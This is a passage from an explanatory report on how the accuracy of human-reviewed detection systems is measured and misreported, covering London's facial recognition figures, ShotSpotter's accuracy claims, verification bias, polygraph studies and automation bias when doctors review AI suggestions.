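Officers in the London trials lost four people whose matches they had found credible. Under the College's definitions, those four matches would count as true alerts. But 14 of the 22 people whom the officers did catch were the wrong person. If the same proportion of the lost people were wrongly matched, two or three of the four alerts were false.

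The College's false alert rate is the number of people who set off a false alert, confirmed or not, divided by the number who pass through the area that the camera can search. An officer's opinion can decide whether an alert counts as false, so a mistaken opinion changes the rate. If an officer accepts a false match and then loses track of the person, the alert counts as true and the rate goes down. The rate goes up if an officer rejects a correct match and lets a wanted person walk away, because the alert is recorded as false.

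The other main measure, the true recognition rate, is how often the system recognises people on its watchlist when they pass a camera. In normal use this can't be measured, because nobody knows how often wanted people pass unnoticed. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) explains that forces can measure it only by putting police officers or staff on a special list, the Blue Watchlist, and having them walk past. The force then knows beforehand who should trigger an alert, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a photograph.

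For the same reason, the true recognition rate leaves out the operator's decision. A wanted person who sets off an alert counts as recognised even if the operator dismisses it. The College describes accuracy as combining the technology with the human decision, but neither measure gives the share of wanted people that the system and operator detect together. Measuring that would require recording how operators judge the alerts set off by the seeded volunteers.

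The College advises that the false alert rate should normally be 0.1% or less. This is a weak standard when few people in the crowd are on the watchlist. If 6 people in every 10,000 set off a correct alert, a force's system could also raise 10 false alerts and stay within the limit, even though 62% of its alerts would be wrong.

### London's figures for 2025 and 2026

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers September 2024 to September 2025 and reports a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, which works out at 10 false alerts. The force's background notes, which appear in Jacques (2025), *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, give a total of 2,077 alerts, so 0.5% of alerts were false by the force's count. Dividing by faces scanned instead of alerts cannot alone explain the drop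 since the trials, because the share of alerts known to be false has also fallen sharply.

Four of the ten people were never stopped, so an identity check can't have shown that those alerts were false. Presumably officers rejected them by eye. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the force and nationally, told a reporter that officers had determined all ten false alerts to be incorrect. But under the College's definitions an alert is false only if officers determine that it is, so the same is true of every recorded false alert. If officers mistook a false match for a true one and never checked it, it would not be among the ten.

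The Metropolitan Police also publishes figures for each deployment in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which has 295 rows for the period from 6 January to 16 October. The threshold was 0.64 in every row, and the watchlists held roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people. The column totals are as follows.

| | Number | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 2,878 | 100% |
| True, confirmed | 2,801 | 97.3% |
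| True, unconfirmed | 49 | 1.7% |
| False, confirmed | 17 | 0.6% |
| False, unconfirmed | 0 | 0% |

The cameras scanned an estimated 4.65 million faces, with about one recorded false alert per 274,000 faces. If all 2,878 alerts had been false, the false alert rate would have been 0.06%, and the force would still have met the College's standard.

The four categories add up to 2,867, which is 11 fewer than the total, because of discrepancies in six rows. Two rows have zeros in all four categories, despite three alerts and three arrests at King's Cross on 16 May and seven alerts in Bromley on 29 September. Another row leaves one alert unclassified, a fourth leaves two, and the remaining two each classify one alert too many. These look like typing errors, and the record has others. For a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October, the force gives a false alert rate of 0.00008%, but one false alert among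 12,308 faces is 0.008%, which is 100 times as high.

Such slips and the unconfirmed alerts could hide some false matches, but not many, provided the confirmed alerts were right. Counting every unconfirmed or unclassified alert as false raises the number of false alerts from 17 to 79 and lowers precision from 99.4% to 97.3%. Unlike the New York officers who responded to gunshot alerts, London's officers recorded a confirmed result for nearly every alert, so how the rest are counted matters far less.

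The false alert rate is less robust. Counting all 79 would make it more than four times as high, though still below 0.002%. The rate also depends on estimates of crowd size, which vary widely. In Wood Green, the cameras scanned 31,360 faces and raised 22 alerts on 18 March, but scanned 4,324 faces and raised 15 alerts on 16 September. The street may have been quieter in September, or the cameras may have covered less of it. Either way, one false alert would have given a rate seven times as high in September as in March.

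### The empty column

Most of the 49 unconfirmed alerts were probably correct, though all of them were entered as true. Among the alerts that officers did confirm as true or false, about 1 in 166 was false. At that rate, a set of 49 would more likely than not contain no false alerts. This estimate would understate the number of false alerts if officers tended to let people go when a match looked doubtful. Entering all 49 as true may still look biased, because nobody verified them. Big Brother Watch complained of this practice long before 2026. Its observers had seen people set off alerts and walk on without being stopped, and the police had sometimes recorded those matches as true.

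The absence of unconfirmed false alerts is harder to explain. Under the College's definitions, an alert belongs in that category when an operator compares the two images, decides that the machine is wrong and leaves the person alone. Officers did this with 16 of 42 alerts in the trials and apparently with 4 of 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025. If the columns for 2026 follow the College's definitions, officers did this with none of that year's 2,878 alerts.

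One possible reason is that the remaining false matches look too convincing to reject from a photograph. This would fit the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, in which volunteers caught fewer of the false matches that had passed stricter settings. Officers may also have begun to approach almost everyone the system flags. Or whoever fills in the record may enter rejected matches as "false, confirmed", even though nobody spoke to the person. The force doesn't define its column headings, so an outsider can't tell which happened.

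After winning a court case over the technology in April 2026, the Metropolitan Police argued in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that trained officers assess alerts and that technology never replaces their judgement. That assurance would mean something different if officers now approach everyone who sets off an alert. Their judgement might still prevent a wrongful arrest, but it would no longer prevent a wrongful stop.

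### Confirmation in the street

An identity check is much better evidence than a glance at two images, but the people who carry it out already know about the system's match. In February 2024 the cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, who later joined Big Brother Watch in the unsuccessful court case. According to the South West Londoner, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. They seem to have trusted the alert more than the documents.

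The opposite mistake, in which officers confirm a match to the wrong person, would be hard to discover. An arrest offers some protection, because the police will probably establish the person's identity at the station. But the 2026 record has 1,496 arrests and 312 other outcomes, so about 1,000 of the confirmed true alerts led to neither. For those, the evidence of a correct match is whatever an officer learned by talking to the person in the street. There are probably few such mistakes, because most people can prove who they are and a wrongly matched person has every reason to do so, but nobody outside the force can check. Garbett asked whether people could have a record of being stopped because of the cameras, and the Mayor of London replied that the police have no duty to make one.

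Critics also use outcomes to measure accuracy. Garbett counts 925 people whom the police stopped in 2025 without taking further action, and 1,130 whom they arrested. In the year the force's report covers, 962 arrests followed 2,077 alerts, and Big Brother Watch objected that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest, as the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reported. These figures are relevant to whether the system is worth the intrusion, but they don't show that it matched the wrong faces, because a sex offender who is obeying a court order sets off a correct alert and isn't arrested.

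Arrests are not a reliable count of correct matches either. Fussey and Murray saw the system flag people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers arrested them for minor offences instead. The faces matched, but the watchlist was out of date. A purchaser would count those alerts as successes if the goal was to match faces, but as errors if it was to find people wanted for serious crimes.

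The "no action" column may include people whom officers never stopped. On 27 February there were 13 alerts at Tottenham Court Road, two of them unconfirmed, and the force recorded outcomes for only 11. The next day in Croydon it recorded outcomes for all 23 alerts, including two unconfirmed ones. The force apparently left out the unconfirmed alerts on the first day and counted them as "no action" on the second. If it kept its 2025 figures in the same way, Garbett's 925 includes some people whom officers never stopped.

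### Small numbers and missing people

Eight of the ten people whom the system falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant, the BBC reported. Whether chance could explain the imbalance depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times, compared with about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were. The result therefore depends on where the force put the cameras. It also depends on the officers' judgments, because a false match that they mistakenly accepted would not appear among the ten.

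The force cites better evidence from the National Physical Laboratory, which found the system accurate and balanced across ethnicity and gender at the thresholds used in London. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* describes a test in which volunteers passed the cameras 4,000 times in London and Cardiff, with the watchlist enlarged to 178,000 images to produce more alerts. The site also reports criticism that there were still too few false matches to support universal claims. Because the organisers know who the volunteers are, such a test can measure the system's hit rate, which a tally of alerts from ordinary deployments cannot do.

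The 2026 record has no column for wanted people who passed the cameras unnoticed. On 5 August in Leytonstone, the cameras scanned 1,699 faces and raised no alerts, and the force's figures would be the same whether no one on the watchlist walked by or several people did. If officers wrongly dismissed a correct match, that miss would also go unrecorded, because they would have no reason to stop the person and check.

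## Selective reporting and selective checking

Detection systems can lose information about their errors in several ways, and London's uncounted misses are one example. A reviewer's decision may go unrecorded. Someone may notice an error but not report it. If nobody checks whether a case was a target, an error can go unnoticed.

The first two are forms of selective reporting, which means recording or publishing only some calls or errors, in a way related to their outcome. The third causes verification bias, the error that arises when a case's chance of being checked depends on how the reviewer called it. All three can happen without bad faith. A company may delete dismissed recordings to protect residents' privacy, and a doctor has good reason not to biopsy a patient whose scan looks clear.

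### Missing records and missing complaints

In the invented example, the reviewer confirms 105 alerts, 60 of which are targets, so precision is 57%. The system misses the other 40 targets, so its hit rate is 60%.

If officers log all 60 true confirmations but only 15 of the 45 false ones, perhaps because they don't think a wasted trip is worth reporting, precision appears to be 80%. Deleting the 310 dismissed alerts inflates the hit rate, because the 10 targets among them can no longer be found. An auditor who checked every remaining case would count 90 targets and put the hit rate at 67%. Leaving unsure calls out of the log has the same effect as the counting rule that drops them.

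Suppose the log is complete, but errors count only if somebody complains. If just 4 of the 45 false confirmations draw a complaint, 101 of the 105 confirmed alerts count as correct, and the system looks 96% accurate. It would look equally accurate if the reviewer had made only four mistakes and all four had drawn complaints. A low number of complaints could therefore mean either that the system is good or that people don't notice or report its errors.

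### Verification bias and its correction

An auditor can check cases directly instead of relying on complaints. Suppose the auditor checks all 105 confirmed alerts and a random 5% of the other 9,895 cases, which include dismissed and unsure alerts as well as cases that never set off an alert.

| | Cases | Checked | Targets found | Weight | Estimated targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 105 | 105 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
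| All other cases | 9,895 | 495 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The auditor finds 62 targets, and the system detected 60 of them, so the hit rate seems to be 97%. But the auditor checked only one in 20 of the unconfirmed cases, so each missed target in the sample represents about 20 in the full set. Giving each a weight of 20 raises the count of missed targets from 2 to 40 and lowers the hit rate to its true value of 60%. The same weighting corrects the false alarm rate from 8.4% (45 of 538 checked non-targets) to the true rate of 0.45%.

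Colin Begg and Robert Greenes worked out this correction for medical tests in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983). They estimated how common the disease was among the checked patients with each test result, and then applied those shares to all patients with that result. In the terms used here:

hit rate = (confirmed cases × share that are targets) ÷ [(confirmed cases × share that are targets) + (other cases × share that are targets)]

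The correction assumes that the choice of which cases to check depends only on recorded facts, such as the reviewer's call. If doctors also refer older patients for biopsy more often, and the records include age, researchers can do the calculation separately for each age group. If a doctor refers a patient because of a hunch and doesn't record it, researchers can't adjust for it.

If the cases to check are chosen badly, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the police check the 495 unconfirmed sounds that neighbours phoned about because they sounded most like gunfire. The checks might then uncover 10 missed targets instead of 2. Without weights, the hit rate would be 60 out of 70, or 86%. With a weight of 20, it would be 60 out of 260, or 23%, and the calculation would imply 260 targets when there are only 100.

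Even a random sample can give a misleading hit rate when it contains so few missed targets. About one time in eight, the auditor's 5% sample would include none of the 40 missed targets, and the corrected hit rate would be 100%. About as often, it would include four or more, and the corrected hit rate would be 43% or less.

### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

Weighting also requires at least some checks in every group, but the decision itself may prevent them. A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court if released. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem, using the computer science term "labels" for the recorded outcomes used to train and test a system. Judges also notice things that aren't in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Released defendants may therefore pose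 less risk than jailed ones with identical files, and weighting by the file's contents won't correct for this.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that uses differences between judges. If courts assign cases at random, the most lenient judge releases many people whom a stricter judge would have jailed, so their outcomes are known. An evaluator starts with the people the lenient judge released and removes those an algorithm rates riskiest until the release rate matches the stricter judge's. The evaluator can then compare how many people in this group and in the group the stricter judge released failed to return to court.

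Gunshot reviewers create the same problem, because a dismissed sound gives the police no reason to investigate. The remedy could work in principle if the company assigned sounds to reviewers at random. An evaluator would take the sounds that the most lenient reviewer published, discard those with the lowest machine scores, and compare the remaining false alarms with a stricter reviewer's. But the method requires knowing reliably whether each published sound was gunfire, and officers often can't establish that.

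Missing outcomes can affect a detection system's training as well as its evaluation. According to the ACLU's *Four Problems with the ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System*, ShotSpotter uses police reports as "ground truth" when training its algorithm. If most of those reports concern sounds that reviewers passed on to police, the training data will include few gunshots that reviewers wrongly dismissed.

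### What ShotSpotter's 97% leaves out

ShotSpotter has claimed 97% accuracy and a 0.5% false positive rate, and has said that both figures came directly from police departments' reports to the company. So these figures depend on complaints, like the 96% in the example. Edgeworth Analytics, which audited the claim, counted 672,496 published incidents from 2019 to 2021 and found that clients had reported 0.36% of them as false.

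New York's records suggest how many false alarms this might miss. At a rate of 0.36%, the city's 940 published incidents in June 2023 would have included three or four false alarms. Officers judged 47 of the 940, or 5%, to be unfounded. They may have been wrong about some of the 47, and New York in 2023 may not have been typical of ShotSpotter's clients in earlier years. Still, a fourteenfold difference is hard to explain unless clients leave many false alarms unreported or the company rejects many of their reports.

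Edgeworth Analytics recognised that clients who seldom report errors could inflate the accuracy figure, and it tested for this. It first removed the clients with the lowest reporting rates, up to the 5th or 10th percentile. It then put them back, assumed they reported as often as the client at that percentile, and counted all the extra reports as errors. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each test.

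This test can only show whether a small number of clients that report unusually few errors distort the average. Ten cities might each have the example's 105 confirmed alerts, 45 of them false. If nine cities report 4 errors each and the tenth reports none, removing the tenth lowers the apparent accuracy from 96.6% to 96.2%, although the true precision is 57% in every city. The client at the 10th percentile is also a poor standard for diligence, since about 90% of clients report more errors. Looking at the clients that report the most would be more informative.

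Clients also have more opportunity to report missed shootings than false alarms. When a resident's call or a patrol leads New York's police to a shooting that the system missed, they notify ShotSpotter immediately. The New York City Comptroller found that enough such errors can earn the city a credit worth two weeks of fees. An officer who finds nothing after a published incident has no comparable evidence of an error, and the contract offers no credit for false alarms. This may help explain why false alarms account for only 0.36 percentage points of the 2.31% error rate in Edgeworth's audit. The rest are missed, misclassified or wrongly located gunshots.

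### The calls that reviewers make

Reviewers dismiss most of the sounds they receive, so most sounds never reach the police. Under their confidential manual, they are to consider whether a sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether its pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", according to the Associated Press. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Employees Not Only Have The Power To Alter Gunshot Reports* puts the share of reports they alter at nearly 10%. ShotSpotter says its data from millions of incidents prove that human review improves accuracy.

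The company may be right, but outsiders would need the dismissed sounds to check. Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) reports that ShotSpotter says it deletes those sounds every 30 hours. Chicago, which stopped using the system in 2024, doesn't own the data the company collected there, according to CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council* (2026).

Police can also influence how sounds are classified. The ACLU reports that a ShotSpotter expert admitted at a 2016 trial that the company had reclassified a sound from a helicopter to a bullet at a police department's request. He said such changes happened "all the time" because the company trusted its customers. The police may well have had good evidence in some of those cases. But if the police request a new label and are also the ones who report errors, the lack of an error report isn't independent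 evidence that the label is correct.

### What the cities counted

Auditors who distrust complaints usually count the evidence that police found. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers 50,176 published incidents between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers' responses led to 4,556 reports of crimes that probably involved guns, or 9.1% of the incidents. Denver police found shell casings after 6,672 of 25,217 incidents between 2020 and June 2026, according to *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (CBS News, 2026). *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (Ramjee and Wong, 2026) reports that Detroit police recovered at least one firearm after 798 of 5,853 incidents between February 2018 and November 2022. Ramjee and Wong's study was still under peer review at the time.

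| City | Published incidents | What counted as evidence | Share with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 50,176 | Report of a probable gun crime | 9.1% |
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | Officers confirmed a shooting | 13% |
| Detroit | 5,853 | A recovered firearm | 13.6% |
| Denver | 25,217 | Shell casings | 26.5% |

These shares can't be used to rank the cities because they are measured differently. Denver's share is about twice Detroit's, but Denver's police recovered only 721 firearms, so Denver's share would be at most 2.9% if it were measured the way Detroit's was.

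Missing records affect these counts too. The Chicago data contain no outcome for 8,346 of the incidents, and leaving those out raises the share from 9.1% to 10.9%. The inspector general also kept 8,379 incidents that dispatchers had marked as duplicates. That number is so close to 8,346 that many of the incidents without an outcome may be duplicates, with the outcome recorded under another entry. If so, 10.9% is the better figure. In Detroit, Ramjee and Wong found only two incidents that led to an arrest in almost five years, while the police chief, according to press reports, credited the system with either 78 or 256 arrests in 2025 alone. Growth in coverage can't plausibly explain such a gap, so the two sides are probably counting different things.

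The word "confirmed" has two meanings. The Chicago inspector general uses it for incidents that ShotSpotter's reviewers confirmed by ear, while in New York it means that police found evidence. SoundThinking's *2025 Environmental, Social & Governance Report* (2026) lists 96.8% "confirmed discharges" and 314 firearm events for the Brazilian city of Niterói, but the case study doesn't explain who confirmed the discharges or how.

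### When officers find nothing

Critics often treat every incident without evidence as a false alarm. A New York City audit found that officers had judged only 5% of incidents unfounded and left 82% unconfirmed, but CBS News reported that the city's system gives false alarms 87% of the time. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the New York City Comptroller, whose office conducted the audit, likewise attributed nearly 87% of police trips to backfiring cars and other loud noises. The Chicago Office of Inspector General said in *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) that its study was about operational value, not the accuracy of the technology. Tuccille's *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them* (2026) nonetheless treats the office's findings as confirmation of a think tank's claim that false-positive rates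 exceed 80% in major cities.

The example shows why finding nothing is weak evidence of a false alarm. Suppose officers respond to all 105 confirmed alerts and find casings, a victim or a witness after 30% of the real gunshots, and never after a false alarm. They then find evidence at 18 incidents and nothing at the other 87. A critic could report that 83% of the alerts were false, and the company, counting only its four complaints as errors, could report that 96% were correct. In fact, 57% of the alerts were real, including 42 of the 87 where officers found nothing.

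The share of incidents with evidence can be turned into an estimate of precision if one knows how often real gunshots leave evidence that officers find:

precision = share of published incidents with evidence ÷ share of real gunshots with evidence

New York's 13% confirmation rate would imply a precision of 26% if officers found evidence after half of all real gunshots, 52% if after a quarter, and 91% if after a seventh. More thorough searches would raise the confirmation rate even if the microphones and reviewers stayed the same. To estimate how often officers find evidence, the city could study shootings it knows about from another source, such as video, and count how often officers found casings. But these shootings probably leave more evidence than average, so this method would tend to underestimate precision.

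The formula also assumes that officers never find evidence after a false alarm. But they might find an old casing, or stop someone carrying an illegal gun that nobody had fired. Chicago's count includes charges for illegal gun possession, and it includes all homicides because the data don't identify the weapon. So 9.1% isn't strictly a minimum for the system's precision, although it is probably well below the true value.

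The company's figure still isn't credible. If officers can't tell what happened at most incidents, neither 97% nor 13% is a good estimate of precision. The low figures are more useful for measuring what a city gets for sending patrols, and the Chicago inspector general sensibly used them that way.

### Fewer calls from residents

Calls to 911 affect New York's counts of both missed and confirmed gunshots, because they can alert the police to a gunshot that the system missed and they count as evidence that a published incident was real. A call isn't always independent evidence, though, because the firecracker that set off the alert may also have sounded like a gun to the caller. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 shootings that officers confirmed in June 2023.

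The system may change how often people call 911. A 2020 study in St. Louis, which the Chicago inspector general cites, found that 911 calls about gunshots fell by about 30% after ShotSpotter was introduced. A University of Michigan (2026) summary attributes a drop in Detroit's 911 calls to less reporting, not fewer gun crimes. Residents may assume that the microphones have already alerted the police.

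If fewer people reported gunfire, the system would seem to miss fewer gunshots because fewer of its misses would come to light. Manhattan's 30 missed or wrongly dismissed shootings in February 2022 gave ShotSpotter a contract score of 78%. If 30% of them had never come to light, the score would have been 83%. Published incidents would also have fewer supporting calls, so the confirmed share could fall. Measured hit rate could therefore rise while measured precision fell, without any change in how well the system detects gunfire.

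False alerts can distort estimates of how many gunshots residents report. Edgeworth Analytics introduces its audit with a Brookings Institution finding that 88% of gunfire incidents go unreported. The Brookings researchers counted gunfire using ShotSpotter's data, so any firecracker the system published as a gunshot would have counted as gunfire that residents failed to report.

### Confessions and the polygraph

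A polygraph, or "lie detector", records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. An examiner then reads the chart and judges the person deceptive or truthful, or the result inconclusive. Police seldom have independent proof of who is lying about a crime, so many studies of real cases have relied on confessions to establish who lied.

A polygraph examiner's call helps to produce the confession that is later used to verify it. Examiners usually press people who fail the test to confess, and let those who pass go home. A guilty person who passes therefore has little reason to confess, and an innocent person who fails normally has nothing to confess, so both kinds of error tend to stay out of the study. The psychologist William Iacono argued in *Can We Determine the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests?* (1991) that this could make a test no better than chance look almost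 perfect.

In a hypothetical example, police investigate 400 crimes, each with two suspects, one of them guilty. A polygraph examiner tests the suspects in random order but secretly tosses a coin instead of reading the chart. As soon as the examiner calls one suspect deceptive, testing stops and that suspect is interrogated. Half of the guilty people who are interrogated confess, and no innocent person does. A confession also clears the other suspect, whose result counts if the examiner had already tested that person.

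| | Called deceptive | Called truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, all tests | 150 | 150 |
| Innocent, all tests | 150 | 150 |
| Guilty, verified by a confession | 75 | 0 |
| Innocent, verified by a confession | 0 | 25 |

The examiner is wrong in 300 of the 600 tests, but all 100 verified calls are correct. Begg and Greenes's correction can't help, because it reweights verified cases and the study has no verified guilty people who passed. Whether someone confesses also depends on whether that person is guilty, which the researcher doesn't know for the unverified cases.

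Asking a second examiner to score the charts without knowing the outcome would show that the coin can't detect lies, but it wouldn't remove the bias for a real test. Confessions come mainly from people whose charts looked deceptive to the first examiner. The second examiner will probably agree about those charts, and the examiners' agreement will look like accuracy. Patrick and Iacono (1991) searched Canadian police files for evidence that didn't depend on the test. Examiners who rescored the charts of people cleared by such evidence correctly classified only a little over half of them.

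Laboratory studies don't need confessions, because the experimenters assign some participants to commit a mock crime and so know who is lying. But participants have much less to fear than real suspects. After weighing both kinds of study, the National Research Council concluded in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) that, for people without training in how to beat the test, polygraphs can detect lies about specific incidents at rates well above chance but well below perfection. It also judged that the published studies almost certainly overstated accuracy in real investigations.

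The council separated the polygraph's accuracy from its usefulness, as the Chicago inspector general did for gunshot detection. Suspects who believe the machine works may confess even if it doesn't. A police department might value those confessions, but a dummy machine could also produce them if suspects believed it worked.

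## Human review of AI output and what its figures show

Organisations that use AI often answer worries about its errors by pointing to the people who review its output. London's police did this for their cameras, and Maryland school officials did it for a gun detector. The argument sounds stronger if the reviewers seldom overrule the AI, because that seems to show the AI is seldom wrong.

A low number of objections is good evidence that the AI is accurate only if reviewers can recognise errors, they judge each case independently of the AI, and someone later checks their decisions against ground truth. Otherwise, the number may be low because reviewers simply go along with the AI.

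### What an override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of an AI's outputs that reviewers reject, and the agreement rate is the rest. Suppose an AI labels each of 1,000 scans as showing a tumour or not, and a doctor reviews every label. Two very different hospitals could report the same override rate:

| | Accurate AI, attentive doctor | Poor AI, deferential doctor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors | 20 | 200 |
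| Errors the doctor corrects | 18 | 18 |
| Correct labels the doctor overrules | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors left after review | 4 | 184 |

The general relation is:

override rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that the reviewer corrects + (1 − AI's error rate) × share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrules

A hospital's log gives only the left-hand side, the rate at which doctors overrule the AI. Many combinations of the three quantities on the right produce 2%, and nobody can tell them apart without ground truth. But doctors who overrule 2% of labels can't have corrected errors in more than 2% of cases, so if other evidence shows that the AI is wrong about a fifth of scans, most of its errors must be going uncorrected.

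A high override rate is also hard to interpret. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use AI software that searches camera images for guns. The Baltimore Banner reported that a state inspector general found fewer than 1% of the software's alerts required a call to the police, so reviewers presumably cancelled nearly all of them. Until a real gun appeared, a reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would have almost the same record.

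A fall in the override rate is also ambiguous. London police officers apparently stopped rejecting facial recognition alerts by eye, which may mean that the matches improved or that the officers trusted the software more.

If an AI is wrong about 2% of scans and a doctor working alone would be wrong about 10%, patients are better off when the doctor defers to the AI. But the system is then only as safe as the AI, so the hospital shouldn't present the doctor's review as an extra safeguard.

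### Readers who received wrong suggestions

Researchers can test whether reviewers judge independently by giving them deliberately wrong suggestions. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. For each image it suggested a BI-RADS category, which is a standard way to record how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists put in the right category:

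| Radiologists | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the AI's correct suggestions by choosing another category. They must also have rejected at least 19.8% of the wrong ones, and perhaps more, since some may have replaced one wrong category with another. Their rejections may therefore have depended little on whether the AI was right. The very experienced radiologists rejected 17.7% of the correct suggestions and at least 45.5% of the wrong ones, so their review gave real but incomplete protection against the AI's errors.

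Most hospitals wouldn't buy an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so there is no baseline for measuring how much good suggestions helped and bad ones hurt. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), but wrong support lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

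*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) also compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers each checked 20 brain scans both ways for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the AI's marks were on harmless features, inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group apparently had three readers, so the study can't show that experience protects readers in general, but its results are consistent with the mammography results.

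An AI that overlooks a target may do more damage than one that adds a false mark. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that radiologists' median hit rate fell from 71% to 39% when AI suggestions missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked less at those cases, according to measurements of their gaze. If radiologists barely look at part of an image, they never weigh any evidence there that contradicts the AI, so telling them to be more sceptical of it may not help much.

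Doctors may also judge a case independently but then follow the AI's advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors gave breast images a BI-RADS category and separately chose what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, their categories were not significantly less accurate, but their choices about treatment and follow-up were. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the plan to follow the wrong estimate. An evaluator who compared only the categories with the AI's output would have missed these changes.

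Training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken a course on using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and evaluating their output. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For one randomly chosen group, the experimenters had put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants and required reviewers to score the answers without knowing who had received which suggestions.

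Patel, who writes a newsletter about healthcare technology, reports that average accuracy was 73.3% in the group shown some wrong suggestions and 84.9% in the other group. Patel gives the reduction as 14 percentage points, which may be an adjusted figure, since the difference between the two averages is 11.6. Both figures understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the first group's cases contained no errors. If accuracy on those cases was unaffected, it must have been about 23 points lower on the rest.

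Researchers chose the errors in these experiments, and no real patient depended on the answers. Doctors at work may take more care or have less time. The exact percentages would probably be different in a hospital, but the experiments show that a reviewer who agrees with an AI may not have reached the same conclusion independently.

### Whether explanations help reviewers reject errors

A reviewer who sees only an AI's answer may have to repeat the whole task to check it. An explanation could save some of that work. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that LLMs can generate plain-language explanations of why a diagnosis seems likely, which can help physicians verify it. But a well-written explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

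The best evidence that explanations help comes from tasks in which people can check them easily. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), reports five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. When a maze was hard, participants who also saw an explanation accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier, as a route drawn through a maze does because anyone can see where it crosses a wall.

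Medical explanations are often harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, which fits the maze experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it reviewed didn't test this directly.

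*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a study in which physicians could revise their diagnoses of rare blood diseases after seeing an LLM's answer, and again after seeing its reasoning. When the LLM gave an answer that the researchers classed as biased, the physicians' diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely uncertain. The confidence interval for the second odds ratio runs from about 7 to about 6,900.

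The outcome measure is also a poor test of deference, because a physician who rejects bad advice and keeps a correct diagnosis has an "unchanged" answer too. Participants tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or negative, so many may have noticed that something was wrong. The study provides no evidence that reasoning protects physicians from bad answers, but it doesn't show that the reasoning misled them either.

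Whether an AI's explanation helps reviewers catch its errors depends on what they can compare the explanation with. A radiologist can examine the spot an AI marks on a scan, but a paragraph about why a diagnosis is likely may only give the reviewer more of the AI's claims to assess.

### When reviewers' calls become the test standard

Reviewers' decisions are convenient labels for training and testing an AI because organisations already collect them. But if the reviewers saw the AI's suggestions first, their decisions contain some of its errors, and a test that uses those decisions as labels will count the errors as correct.

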